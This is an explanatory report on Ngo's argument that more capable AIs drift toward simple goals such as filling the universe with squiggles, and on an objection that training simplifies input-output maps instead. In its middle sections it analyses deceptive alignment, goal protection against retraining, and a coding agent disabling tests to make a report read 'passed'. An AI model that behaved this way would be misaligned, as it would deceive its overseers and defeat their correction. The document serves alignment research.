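# World states or inputs and outputs: how to describe a learned AI system's goals

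## The disagreement and the terms it needs

The field of AI alignment studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Much of its theory concerns which goals a system might end up with and how it would act on them if it became far more capable. Developers of present systems train a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, by changing those numbers until the network's outputs score well. Any goal the network then has came out of this training and was not written in by hand. Researchers therefore have to predict the goals of future systems, and one way to do so is to ask which goals are simple.

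In July 2024 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, published an online essay containing a prediction of this kind. He set out an argument that smarter AIs will converge on simple goals about the world, based on the premise that intelligent systems compress what they represent. His example was the goal of filling the universe with copies of some tiny pattern that means nothing to humans. Ngo presented the argument as his reconstruction of a view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI. He did not claim that it was new or that he endorsed it.

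A commenter on the essay objected to its starting point, because Ngo seemed to be treating an AI as a function from one state of the universe to another. The commenter granted that anything is such a function in a sense (a falling stone also takes the universe from one state to another), but thought that the tendency to simplify operates inside the system, where an AI works more like a function from digital inputs to digital outputs. The commenter did not think that goals about particular configurations of the universe are at all simple for a function of that type.

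The objection is only three sentences long and leaves its terms undefined. Ngo and the commenter agree that something gets simpler, but they disagree about where this happens, and therefore about which language to use when measuring how simple a goal is.

### Inputs, outputs and the world

Suppose a company sells payroll software, and customers complain that it pays some overtime twice. An engineer gives a ticket (a short written description of the bug) to a coding agent, an AI system that changes computer programs. The agent opens files, runs commands, edits some code, runs the company's automatic tests, reads the test report, and hands in a patch (a set of changes to the program).

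Everything that reaches the agent is an input: the text of the ticket, the contents of the files, the test report. Everything that it sends out is an output, whether a command, a line of code or a message to the engineer. Both are digital, which is to say that they are strings of symbols from a fixed stock. The policy is the function from everything the system has received so far to what it outputs next. If iₜ stands for the input at step t and oₜ for the output, then

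oₜ = π(i₁, i₂, …, iₜ),

where π is the policy. A language model gets its own earlier outputs back as part of its next input, so the formula covers those too. Where a system picks its outputs partly at random, π gives a probability for each possible output.

The world state is a full description of everything inside and outside the system at one time. It includes the program on the company's servers, the money in the employees' bank accounts, and the electrical charges in the chips that run the agent. The agent never receives the world state as an input, but it can have a world model, the part of a system that predicts how the world behaves and responds to the system's actions. For instance, a coding agent with a good world model would predict that a changed overtime rule will alter next month's payslips, even though it never receives a payslip as an input.

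A history is a sequence of any of these things over time. There are world histories (w₁, w₂, …, wₙ), input histories (i₁, i₂, …, iₙ), and histories of inputs and outputs together (i₁, o₁, i₂, o₂, …, iₙ, oₙ).

It can be hard to say where an agent's inputs end and the world begins. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, illustrates the difficulty with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game that he observes only through the screen and acts on only through the controller, so the game is just a function from button presses to pixels. Emmy acts in real life and is part of the world she is trying to influence. The best-known mathematical model of an ideal agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, describes an agent like Alexei, whose every action is a function of all previous actions, observations and rewards. Real agents are like Emmy and, according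 to the survey, have no well-defined input and output channels. One reason is that a large enough environment may contain copies of the agent. If one copy of a coding agent reviews another copy's patches, the review is an input to the copy that wrote the patches and also an output of the policy they share.

For a system that exchanges text with a server, one can reasonably draw the line at the text, but whoever describes the system is still choosing where to draw it.

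### What a goal can be a function of

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Formally, it is a function U from some set X to the real numbers. Describing a goal this way implies nothing about feelings or conscious wishes. It also leaves open what X contains, and there are at least five candidates.

| What the goal is a function of | Form | Example for the coding agent |
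|---|---|---|
| World states | U(wₙ) | In the end, the payroll program works for its users |
| World histories | U(w₁, …, wₙ) | The program works for its users, and the repair destroyed no records along the way |
| Input histories | U(i₁, …, iₙ) | The test report reads "passed" |
| Input-output histories | U(i₁, o₁, …, iₙ, oₙ) | Tickets of one form get patches of another form |
| The system's internal concepts | U(c₁, …, cₖ), where the system computes each c from its inputs | A feature inside the network that roughly means "bug fixed" is active |

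This report uses "world-state goal" loosely, for any goal whose utility function takes states or histories of the world as its argument, so the term covers both of the first two rows. The two differ in whether it matters how the world reaches its final state. An agent that scores only the final state is indifferent between a clean repair and one that takes the payroll system offline for a week, as long as everything ends up the same.

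An input goal is a goal about what the system receives, such as a test report or a reward signal (a number that a training program sends to the system to grade its behaviour). These inputs are themselves part of the world. The word "passed" sits in a computer's memory, and a full world state includes that memory, so we can rewrite any input goal as a goal about a small region of the world. An input goal differs from other world-state goals in that it must give the same score, U(w) = U(w′), to any two world histories w and w′ that deliver the same inputs to the system. Suppose that the patch stops the double payments in one history but only disables the test that checks for them in another. The report reads "passed" in both, so the input goal scores them equally, while the goal that the program works for its users gives them different scores.

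The fourth row describes a habit of answering one kind of ticket with one kind of patch. This is hardly a goal in the everyday sense, because the agent can have the habit without comparing outcomes. Yet some utility function always fits it. One such function assigns 1 to every history in which each output is the one that the policy π produces, and 0 to every other history. An agent that maximizes this function behaves exactly as π does. A function like this exists for any deterministic policy, including a useless one. An input-output description can therefore be either the policy itself or a utility function over histories of inputs and outputs, and the utility function need not add any information to the policy.

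With a goal over internal concepts, the network first computes features from its inputs, and the goal then assigns a number to those features. Another commenter on Ngo's essay described goals this way. The two steps together are still a function of the inputs, but this kind of goal deserves its own row because a rule that would be long and awkward in terms of raw text may be short in terms of the network's features. A system's ontology is the set of concepts in which it represents the world. Human labels for those concepts can mislead. For example, a feature that researchers call "bug fixed" might closely track the program's condition, or it might respond mostly to cheerful closing messages on tickets.

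These five are not the only options. Another participant in the discussion suggested that goals could be about the behaviour of abstract algorithms or the properties of mathematical structures, regardless of where or how a physical computer runs them. Ngo's dispute with the first commenter does not depend on that option.

### How to measure simplicity

The standard mathematical measure of simplicity is description length, also known as Kolmogorov complexity. The description length of a thing x, written K(x), is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces x. A text that repeats "ab" a million times has two million letters, but one line of code prints it, so its description length is small. The shortest program that prints the results of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the list of results.

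K(x|y) is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces x when given y. If x is a novel with one word changed, K(x) is large, as it is for any novel. But if y is the original novel, K(x|y) is tiny, because the program needs only the location of the change and the new word.

K(x) depends on the programming language, but changing the language alters it by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. This number hardly matters for a long x, but a goal may be very short, and then the choice of language can decide which of two goals counts as simpler. No program can compute K(x) for every x, so in practice people who compare the simplicity of goals are estimating. Ngo himself called arguments of this sort vague and speculative.

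The same goal can therefore be short in one description and long in another. "The program works for its users" is a short phrase for a reader who already has the concepts of a program, a user and a correct payment. A rule that expressed this goal purely in terms of strings of characters would need to include a procedure for working out, from the characters, what happens to people's pay. That procedure is a large part of a world model. If M is the world model and U the goal, K(U|M) may be small even when K(U) is large. The goal that the report reads "passed" is easy to state as a rule about text, since the rule only has to search for six letters. It takes much longer to state as a condition on the arrangement of matter, which has to pick out a particular computer, a region of its memory, and the code by which electrical charges represent letters.

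*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn about a universe that contains it, addresses the same problem in prediction. A hypothesis that starts from the state of the universe, such as a quantum wavefunction, has to include a translation from that state into the agent's observations, such as a camera's pixel values, and another from the agent's actions to their physical effects. Both translations make the hypothesis considerably longer. How much this matters is debatable. An idealized learner could overcome the extra length after a limited number of wrong predictions, but it may be a bigger obstacle for practical algorithms, which have to learn from limited data.

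### Why the choice matters for more capable systems

During training, it may be impossible to tell from an agent's behaviour which description is right. Suppose that every ticket the coding agent sees comes with thorough tests that it cannot change, and that the usual kind of patch is always the right repair. Then an agent that aims at working software, an agent that aims at the word "passed" and an agent that writes the usual patch out of habit will all submit the same patches.

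When a more capable agent has more options, the descriptions lead to different predictions. Suppose it can now edit the test files. If its goal is that the program works for its users, it has no reason to weaken a test and some reason to look for faults that the tests miss. If its goal is the word "passed", rewriting the test is as good as repairing the program, and often quicker. The habit description, "tickets of one form get patches of another", supports only the prediction that familiar tickets will keep getting familiar patches. It doesn't settle what happens with an unfamiliar ticket, which depends on how the learned function extends to inputs unlike those in training. If the goal is over internal concepts, the behaviour depends on what activates the "bug fixed" feature in the new situation, and an edited test may or may not activate it.

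The claim that goals get simpler as systems get more capable yields a forecast about the coding agent only if we know which of its possible goals is simplest, and that depends on how the goals are described. A goal about matter spread across the universe can be very short when described in terms of physical objects and places. For a system that takes in and puts out text, the length of the same goal depends on how much of a world model the system already contains and whether the goal can be specified using that model.

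## The argument that smarter systems come to have simple goals about the world

The background to Ngo's argument is an old thought experiment about a paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns everything within reach into paperclips. People usually tell the story as a warning about careless instructions, in which the AI makes paperclips because somebody told it to. Yudkowsky has said that he meant a different case, in which training goes wrong and leaves the AI with a goal its developers never chose. That goal is to make molecules of a certain shape, and any likeness to a paperclip is accidental. He now calls these shapes squiggles, and an AI that fills the universe with them a squiggle maximizer.

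Ngo gives an argument for expecting squiggles in particular, out of the many ways training could go wrong. He uses "representation" to mean the information that a system needs in order to use a concept, and he argues that systems compress their representations more as they become more intelligent. The goals that are simplest to represent, he says, add up value over many small parts of a very large region, as the goal of making squiggles does. He concludes that the goals of increasingly intelligent systems will move towards goals of that kind.

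### Intelligence and compression

Ngo takes intelligence to be the ability to find and use patterns in the world. A system that recognizes a cat in a grid of pixels can store "cat" and the details that the pattern doesn't account for, instead of every pixel. Compression programs work in roughly the same way. Marcus Hutter, who devised the AIXI model, is the best-known advocate of the view that intelligence is compression, and set up a prize for compressing text.

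The link between prediction and compression is exact. If a model gives probability p to the symbol that comes next, a program that uses the model can store that symbol in about −log₂ p bits. A symbol given probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one given probability 1/1024 takes ten. Better predictions therefore make shorter files. Ngo thinks the success of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns by predicting missing parts of its data, vindicates Hutter's view. He claims that an intelligent system must compress its representations somehow, whatever its training method, just as a successful science must find short descriptions of its data whether the ideas come from debate or from dreams.

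This calculation shortens the data, given the model, but the model itself may be enormous. Several commenters thought that Ngo had moved too quickly from shorter data to a simpler model. One argued that smarter animals may well compress more than simpler ones, but that a mind with plenty of storage gains nothing from simplifying a representation to the point where it works worse.

Ngo concedes much of this in his second essay. Heavily compressed knowledge is slow to use. In theory, all of chemistry follows from the Standard Model of particle physics, but hardly anyone could work out the behaviour of an everyday object that way. Humans and language models both keep huge numbers of facts ready for immediate use, and Ngo expects that a superintelligence would too, because looking up a fact is faster than deriving it. A system with compressed representations may therefore keep uncompressed ones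 as well. Learning a new general principle can even increase the total amount it stores, since it keeps the facts along with the principle.

To repair the argument, he replaces compression with what he calls systematicity, the extent to which a system stores its representations in a hierarchy and could rederive the ones at the bottom from simple ones at the top. He gives the example of a park ranger who knows many facts about the park's animals and then learns evolutionary theory. The ranger could now forget some of the facts and rederive them when necessary, but wouldn't, because they are useful to have at hand. Instead, the theory organizes the facts under categories such as costly signalling (displays that are hard to fake because they take a lot of resources) and kin altruism (helping relatives). It also helps the ranger predict the behaviour of animals new to the park.

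Ngo also compares minds to organizations. A simple representation is like a company with few employees, and a systematic representation is like a company with few competing power blocs. He admits he can't justify the new claim rigorously.

The repair makes the claim about intelligence more believable but weakens its connection to goals. If everything in a mind became shorter, its goals would have to as well. But a mind that becomes more systematic can keep all its detailed aims under a simple principle, just as the ranger keeps the facts about animals. The argument then works only if the simple principle overrides the detailed aims when they conflict.

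### Which goals are simple to represent

The property that Ngo considers first is decomposability. A decomposable goal is one whose total value is the sum of the values of separate parts. Such a goal is simpler, he argues, because its description can deal with one small part at a time and leave out how the parts affect each other. The goal of making squiggles can be written as

U(w₁, …, wₙ) = Σₜ Σᵥ u(wₜ,ᵥ),

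where wₜ,ᵥ is the content of a small volume v at time t, and u is 1 if that volume contains a squiggle and 0 if it doesn't. A program that computes U consists of a squiggle detector and an instruction to run it everywhere and add up the results. So K(U) is at most K(u) plus a constant for the adding, however large the region is.

The formula adds up value over time and space. A goal is decomposable over time if each moment has its own value, as when a training program adds up the rewards from every step. The goal that a payroll system never loses a record is not decomposable in this way, because a single loss violates it, however well the system works afterwards. A goal is decomposable over space if each volume has its own value. Smaller volumes make a goal more decomposable, which is why Ngo's example involves molecules. Freedom and justice are at the other extreme, because nobody could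 measure how much of either there is in a cubic nanometre.

A goal can also be decomposable over possible worlds. An agent that is unsure what will happen can give each possible outcome a value, multiply it by the outcome's probability, and add up the results. Not every preference fits this pattern. Suppose two equally ill patients need the only dose of a drug, and a doctor would rather toss a coin than choose either of them. The toss leads to one of the same two outcomes the doctor could have chosen directly, so its value would be the average of theirs. An average of two numbers can't be higher than both, so no such sum can produce the doctor's preference.

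Ngo gave risk aversion as another exception, but a commenter corrected him. An agent that values a world at the square root of the number of squiggles in it will prefer 45 squiggles for certain (√45 ≈ 6.7) to an even chance of 100 or none (½ × √100 = 5). This agent is risk-averse and still adds value over possible worlds, but it doesn't add value over space, because the square root of a total is not the sum of the square roots of its parts.

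Finally, a goal is decomposable over features if the agent can score each feature of an outcome separately. Someone who gives a program one point for each unit of speed and two for each unit of clarity has such a goal. If they consider a fast program worthless unless it is correct, their goal is not decomposable, because the value of speed depends on correctness.

Decomposability alone doesn't lead to an AI that fills the universe with anything. An AI could aim to have as many squiggles as possible in this room, and once the room was nearly full it would have little use for more resources. Ngo therefore adds a second property, broad scope, which means that a goal has no tight limits on where it applies. He claims that the broader goal is also the simpler one. "In this room" has fewer words than a definition of a region of spacetime, but the concept of a room comes from human customs and has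 many unclear cases, such as whether the room includes the doorway, the cupboard, or the space above a partition that stops short of the ceiling. A rule that settled all such cases would be long. "In our lightcone" refers to the part of spacetime that signals from here could reach without travelling faster than light, and physics defines it precisely. "On this planet" is somewhere between the two in simplicity.

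A goal with no limit looks even simpler, and Ngo said so in an earlier version of the essay. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, pointed out that unbounded utility functions violate conditions of rational choice. For example, a gamble that pays 2 squiggles with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on has an infinite expected value, because every term adds 1 to the sum. Doubling every prize makes the gamble plainly better, but its expected value is still infinite, so an agent that compares expected numbers of squiggles can't prefer it. Ngo concluded that unbounded goals probably have hidden complexity. He also noted that the lightcone is not a tidy boundary if there are many universes.

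One commenter doubted that compression leads to goals about small things. Convolutional networks, a standard design for recognizing images, begin by evaluating each small patch of an image separately, much as a spatially decomposable goal would. The features in their later layers are highly compressed, often to a yes or no, such as whether there is a dog, yet they respond to large parts of the image. The commenter expected that an advanced AI that had learned to see this way would end up caring about large structures whose parts interact.

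Ngo replied that the representation of a dog includes the neurons for fur, mouth, nose and barking as well as the one that responds to dogs. If those weren't counted, every concept with its own neuron would be equally simple. The commenter answered that Ngo was using "compressed" in two senses. A representation is compressed if a few active features tell the system what it needs to know about an input, while a function is simple if it takes few numbers to write down. A network that reduces a photograph to "dog" has a compressed representation but probably not a simple function, because it needs a great many parameters to do this. Ngo's case for compression is mostly about describing data briefly, and his case for squiggles is about short functions, so the first supports the second less than it seems to when the same word is used for both. Ngo claimed only that the conclusion was plausible.

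### Whether goals simplify along with beliefs

Even if beliefs become simpler or better organized, goals might not, because they don't have to match the world as beliefs do. An AI with an elegant theory of physics could still have a messy goal, such as good payroll software. Some researchers find this hopeful because, if advanced AIs understand human concepts, developers may only have to direct the AIs' goals at those concepts.

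Ngo gives two reasons to doubt that goals are exempt. One is that goals and beliefs are not clearly distinct. Wanting Y as a means to X is much like believing that Y would be good for X. Even wanting X for its own sake resembles believing that X would be good, with "good" left vague. If a mind stores goals and beliefs in the same form, whatever simplifies its beliefs should also affect its goals.

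The other reason is that an agent's goals have to guide its actions even when they conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. An agent with many conflicting goals and no easy way to settle the conflicts will act incoherently. An agent that pursues its goals hard will also run into cases that its concepts don't cover, because extreme plans tend to produce unusual situations. It can decide each such case arbitrarily, which adds more and more exceptions to its concepts, or it can systematize its goals by looking for a principle that decides them all. Ngo sees the same choice in moral philosophy, where a strange thought experiment leads some philosophers to add an exception to their theory and others to accept a conclusion that most people find repugnant.

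A commenter objected that this conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any goal. Ngo replied that the thesis is about which agents are possible, not which are likely. If goals and beliefs were unrelated, a superintelligence would be as likely as a human to have goals about souls or phlogiston (a substance chemists once thought was released when things burn).

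Among animals, though, smarter species seem to have more complex goals. As another commenter put it, a dog's goals look more complex than a paramecium's, and a human's more complex than a dog's. The mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people couldn't state. A smarter mind may represent any given thing more briefly, but it also represents things that a simpler mind doesn't represent at all, as humans represent calculus and mice don't. The commenter who had brought up the orthogonality thesis similarly said that, in their own experience, growing wiser since childhood had meant caring about more intricate things.

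The same commenter raised a possible reply and then rejected it. Smarter minds draw finer distinctions, and some of these allow new, very simple goals that a simpler mind couldn't have formed. But the commenter thought finer distinctions should produce new complicated goals just as readily, so they give no reason to expect the simple ones. Systematicity offers a better answer, since a mind can have more goals than before and still have them better organized, but that answer gives up the idea that the goals taken together get shorter to describe. Ngo and his critics argued at length about a separate question, whether a goal keeps its content when the concepts that express it change.

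### How training could simplify a goal without changing behaviour

Developers don't reward squiggles, so an AI that produced them during training would score badly, and training would change it until it stopped. Ngo therefore has to explain how the goal could change while the behaviour stays good. His explanation is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves as its developers intend because it understands that it is in training and that their trust will help it reach its own goals later.

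Suppose the coding agent from the payroll example has some goal that reaches far beyond payroll. It knows that bad patches would lead the developers to retrain it or switch it off, so it writes good ones. An agent with a completely different far-reaching goal would do the same for the same reason, so the developers could learn almost nothing about an agent's goal from its behaviour.

Training usually includes regularization, which is any pressure towards simpler networks, such as a penalty on large parameters. In simplified form, training looks for a system with a low value of

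L(g) = E(g) + λC(g),

where E(g) is the error in the behaviour of a system with goal g, C(g) is the complexity of representing that goal, and λ sets how much complexity counts. If every goal in some group leads to the same good behaviour, then E(g) is the same for all of them and only C(g) distinguishes them. The simplest goal in the group gets the best score. Many people hope that regularization will remove a bad goal while the system is busy behaving well. On this account it would make the goal simpler, and it could do so even to a system that began with the goal its developers intended.

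The goals in this group cannot be arbitrarily simple. The simplest utility function gives every outcome the same value, but a system with that function would have no reason to earn trust, so its behaviour would get worse and E(g) would rise. The remaining goals make cooperation worthwhile as a means of achieving them, and Ngo thinks nearly any goal with a broad scope does this. The mechanism also assumes that regularization simplifies the goal itself, but a penalty on parameters acts on the whole network that turns inputs into outputs, so the input-output objection applies here.

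### The comparison with hedonic utilitarians

Ngo uses people as evidence that a mind can move towards goals of this kind. In earlier work he described value systematization, in which an agent comes to treat its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His main example is utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize total welfare. A convinced utilitarian still values honesty and kindness, but now regards them as rules of thumb for increasing welfare. This hardly changes their everyday behaviour, but it can drastically change their judgments about unusual cases.

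Utilitarians disagree about what welfare is, and Ngo orders their answers by how simple each one is and what it gives up for that simplicity. On the objective-list view, welfare consists of several goods, such as knowledge and friendship. This keeps most of what people care about, but somebody has to specify the list. Preference utilitarians count the satisfaction of any preference. They need no list, but they have to define a preference and give preferences that seem pointless the same weight as others. Hedonic utilitarians count only pleasure and pain. The most extreme of them would fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, even if no humans were left to feel it. Ngo argues that once science can describe pleasure in terms of neurons, this amounts to maximizing squiggles, where the squiggle is a small brain circuit. He adds that sympathy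 for hedonic utilitarianism correlates with intelligence, which he calls a somewhat worrying sign.

Commenters questioned nearly every part of the comparison. They argued that pure hedonic utilitarianism is rare among philosophers, so it is a poor guide to where careful moral thinking leads. They also pointed to people who profess it but still listen to complicated music and raise families, which suggests that it hasn't replaced their other values. Another objection was that differences among humans cover a tiny part of the range of possible intelligence, and nobody thinks chimpanzees are closer to hedonic utilitarianism than ants are. Ngo agreed that most professed hedonic utilitarians are not fully committed, but still found it striking that they care about hedonium at all.

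Some people do care about it, which shows that a mind can simplify its values this far by reasoning, but isn't evidence that most minds would. These people were also doing philosophy, where simplicity counts in a theory's favor, and an AI that fixes software may never face a similar incentive.

### Systems that protect their goals

In the second essay, Ngo looks for principled reasons why a system's goals would not become as simple as possible. Humans might prevent this by examining networks' internals, training them on cases designed to provoke bad behaviour, or choosing different designs. He finds this quite plausible, especially if people have powerful AI tools, but notes that it comes close to assuming that alignment will succeed.

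He puts more weight on the possibility that the AIs will prevent it. An agent with a goal has a reason to keep that goal, because a successor with a different goal wouldn't pursue it. To the extent that it has a choice, such an agent will give up other things to avoid the change, even some intelligence. Higher intelligence might weaken human control, but it doesn't weaken this reason. Ngo calls the idea an intuition and says that it counts mainly against squiggles and much less against other bad goals, since an AI could also succeed in protecting a complicated bad goal.

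This doubt also affects the story about training. A system that behaves well now so that it can pursue its goal later already understands that training can change it, so it has a reason to protect that goal from regularization. It may not be able to, since the training program adjusts the network's parameters without needing the system's cooperation. Ngo planned a third essay on the question, with a research programme he called coalitional agency. He wanted to know how the theory of ideal agents would change if keeping existing goals mattered as much as simplicity. AIXI is built on simplicity alone, giving more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs.

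### Yudkowsky's own reasons for expecting squiggles

Yudkowsky replied to the essay meant to reconstruct his view and gave different reasons. He said that what matters for his warning is that squiggles have no value, even to someone with a very generous idea of what is valuable. In his view, they don't have to be small or simple. They could be giant mechanical clocks, and a nickel squiggle as large as a solar system would be no better than a tiny one.

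He does think that small squiggles are more likely than chance, but his reason is that agents economize. If each object scores one point and resources are limited, the best plan is to make each object as small as it can be while still counting. Similarly, people would rather buy a cookie for a dollar than for a hundred thousand dollars. This reasoning doesn't depend on compression, so it applies to any goal of maximizing a count, even one that takes a long time to describe. An AI that wanted as many working clocks as possible would make them tiny, even though a working clock takes longer to define than a squiggle. The reasoning also applies to an agent with many goals, as long as one of them is to maximize a count. Ngo's argument allows for many goals too, but it is meant to explain why any of them would be about squiggles.

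Ngo asked how likely it was that a misaligned superintelligence would mainly value small molecular squiggles. Yudkowsky said he had never considered the question, and offered odds of about 1 to 3 (a probability of 25%), which he thought might be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude in either direction. An error of a factor of ten would put the probability anywhere from about 3% to 77%, so the estimate shows little more than that he takes the possibility seriously but doesn't assume it is true.

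He also said he wouldn't be shocked if such systems' goals turned out far more complicated than human ones. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers during training, might create internal preferences much faster than evolution and learning did in humans. A good share of these preferences might survive when the system reflects on what it wants, though he thought this much less likely than their being created in the first place. Alternatively, the first version of the system's reflection might contain a lot of odd, detailed noise that then becomes permanent.

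## The objection that training simplifies a map from inputs to outputs

Ngo's account of training relies on pressures such as a penalty on large parameters. These pressures act on a network, which maps inputs to outputs. The commenter who raised the input-output objection therefore expected training to simplify that map, and doubted that a goal about configurations of the universe would end up simple. The comment doesn't derive this conclusion, but the missing steps are fairly easy to supply.

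### From parameters to tokens

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text from a fixed list, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Its parameters θ determine a policy π_θ, which gives the probability of each possible next token after any sequence of tokens. The training program compares the model's outputs with a target, calculates an error and changes θ to reduce it. The program never handles a world state, because even when developers care about an outcome, such as whether employees get the right pay, it receives only a digital record of that outcome, such as a test report or a reviewer's rating.

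Training therefore ranks whole functions, whereas a trained system that searches through its possible outputs for a good one ranks outputs. *An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization* distinguishes the two rankings by the domains of their criteria, which are functions for the criterion used in training and outputs for the criterion inside the trained system. The criterion for ranking outputs can be very short even when the function that contains it is very long.

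The goal of filling the universe with squiggles is an example of this. Ngo counted it as simple because a program for it needs only a squiggle detector and an instruction to add up the results over every small volume of space. But to turn the goal into a rule for choosing the next token, a program has to work out what arrangement of matter probably lies behind the tokens received so far, and how each possible output would change it. The instruction to add up is still one line, but the world model it runs over makes up nearly all of the program. Additivity over space is a property of outcomes, so it doesn't make the program simpler until the program can represent outcomes.

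The policies that are shortest to describe in terms of tokens are dull, such as giving the same output every time or copying the last input. Among policies that also do well in training, the short ones apply one rule to many texts, for example by indenting new code to match the rest of the file. Goals about inputs can be short too. The goal of receiving the word "passed" as often as possible needs only a text search and a counter, and it adds up over time much as a squiggle goal adds up over space. So even if the commenter is right about where the simplifying happens, strange and extreme goals remain possible, though they would be about text.

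The usual training score for a language model is itself a sum over tokens:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log₂ π_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of the training text. Someone might take this as a sign that the model's own goal will be decomposable. However, the sum is the criterion by which training ranks functions, and the trained function need not contain it. At this stage of training the next token that the model receives is also the one in the text, whatever it predicted, so its predictions have no later effects for it to steer. Coding agents usually go through reinforcement learning as well, in which the model acts and a program rewards the results. A single score may then cover a whole task, such as whether the tests pass at the end.

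### Which simplicity training favours

The objection works only if training favours simple functions. There is good evidence that it does, but researchers measure simplicity in several ways that don't obviously agree.

One approach looks at the parameter-function map, which maps each setting of the parameters to the function the network then computes. Many settings give the same function. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argued in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that randomly chosen parameters give simple functions far more often than complex ones. This claim concerns networks before training. According to *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), it carries over to trained networks if training behaves roughly like a random choice among the parameter settings that fit the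 data.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested the idea on functions that take seven binary digits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function amounts to a list of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such functions. The researchers set the parameters of a ten-layer network at random a hundred million times and recorded which functions came up. As a stand-in for K(f), they used a measure of how well a standard compression method shortens the list. The probability of a function fell off roughly exponentially with its complexity:

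P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

with a and b constant. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so a learner that picked evenly among all functions would nearly always get a complex one. In an ordinary network the fall in probability about cancels this growth, and the network is roughly as likely to land at one level of complexity as at another.

They then weakened the bias in one type of network by drawing the initial parameters from a wider range, which makes complex functions more likely. They trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. The network with the weaker bias did much worse on the unseen inputs when the target function was simple, and both did badly when it was very complex. A learner that chose with equal probability among all 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance. Because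 the two networks differed only in the spread of their initial parameters, this is stronger evidence that the bias affects performance on unseen inputs than a correlation between simplicity and success would be.

Mingard and colleagues measured the complexity of a list of outputs, without reference to goals or to anything the inputs might describe. This fits the commenter's picture well. But a function with 128 possible inputs doesn't need a world model, so the result doesn't show how the bias works in a network that has one.

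Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the volume of the region around a network's parameters in which its behaviour stays much the same. A smaller region takes more bits to specify, so they treat the negative logarithm of the volume as the network's information content. By this measure, a language model becomes more complex as it trains, so the bias towards simplicity is best understood as a preference among functions that fit the data about equally well.

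Another measure of simplicity is the size of the parameters. Most training includes weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, connected this to description length for looped networks, which apply the same layers over and over with unlimited memory. Their parameters are multiples of some fixed step δ. If f is a function from strings to strings, then among all the networks that compute it,

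min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f).

Here ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, each raised to the power p, and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The logarithm comes from the positions of the nonzero parameters. Each one's value holds only a few bits, but its position among N others holds about log₂ N more, so N parameters can store about N log₂ N bits.

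This theorem covers the kind of function the commenter had in mind, but it concerns the best possible network, which training may never find. Musat also showed that setting the parameters of larger and larger networks independently at random gives either hardly any networks with small parameters or almost only networks that never output anything. So a preference for small parameters and a preference for functions that random parameters often produce may favour different functions.

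In residual networks, a common design without loops, minimizing a certain norm of the parameters comes close to finding the smallest circuit that fits the data, to within a power of 2 (Jacot, 2025, *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*). For squiggles, circuit size differs greatly from program length. A program can check any number of volumes with one loop, whereas a circuit has no loops and needs a separate detector for each volume. Ngo calls the squiggle goal simple because its length doesn't grow with the region, but this holds only for programs, not for circuits that check each volume. A network could instead keep an estimate of the total number of squiggles, but its world model would have to supply that estimate. Program length may be a better measure for language models that write out their reasoning and read it back, because this gives them a kind of loop.

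Philosophers have questioned whether "simple" has a fixed meaning here. The background is a puzzle about why networks do well on new examples. A large network can fit its training data perfectly even when researchers replace the labels with random ones, yet the same network trained on the real labels also does well on examples it hasn't seen. Classical learning theory can't explain this because its guarantees require a limited class of possible functions, and a network that can fit random labels can represent too many functions for those guarantees to apply. Many newer explanations appeal to the simplicity of the particular function that training finds.

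Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity to success on new data, and that a function which is short in one encoding is long in another. Counting parameters doesn't solve this, because the curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, yet with the right α they can match any pattern of yes and no labels on any number of suitably placed points.

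The input-output objection survives this criticism because it only needs a claim about which functions training produces, whether or not simplicity is a sign of truth. A network's design also makes the choice of encoding less arbitrary, because it determines which functions need only small parameters and which appear often when parameters are chosen at random. But the length of a goal then has to be measured in a particular kind of network, and neither Ngo nor the commenter can infer it from how short the goal sounds in English.

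### Counting the bits

For a system that plans, one can write a program for its policy by joining a world model M, a goal U and a planner P, which searches for outputs that the model predicts will score well. Up to small terms for joining the parts,

K(π) ≤ K(M) + K(U|M) + K(P).

The sign is ≤ because a shorter program might produce the same policy. Suppose the payroll agent has the following invented figures.

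| Part of the program | Goal: the program works for its users | Goal: the report reads "passed" |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 1,000,000,000 bits | 1,000,000,000 bits |
| Planner | 100,000 bits | 100,000 bits |
| Goal, given the world model | 300 bits | 60 bits |
| Total | 1,000,100,300 bits | 1,000,100,060 bits |

The totals differ by 240 bits, or about one part in four million. If training only mildly favors a smaller total, this difference could easily be too small to affect the result. But if training chose each function with probability proportional to 2^(−K), and these totals were the true lengths, the agent that wants the word "passed" would be 2²⁴⁰ (more than 10⁷²) times as likely as the other.

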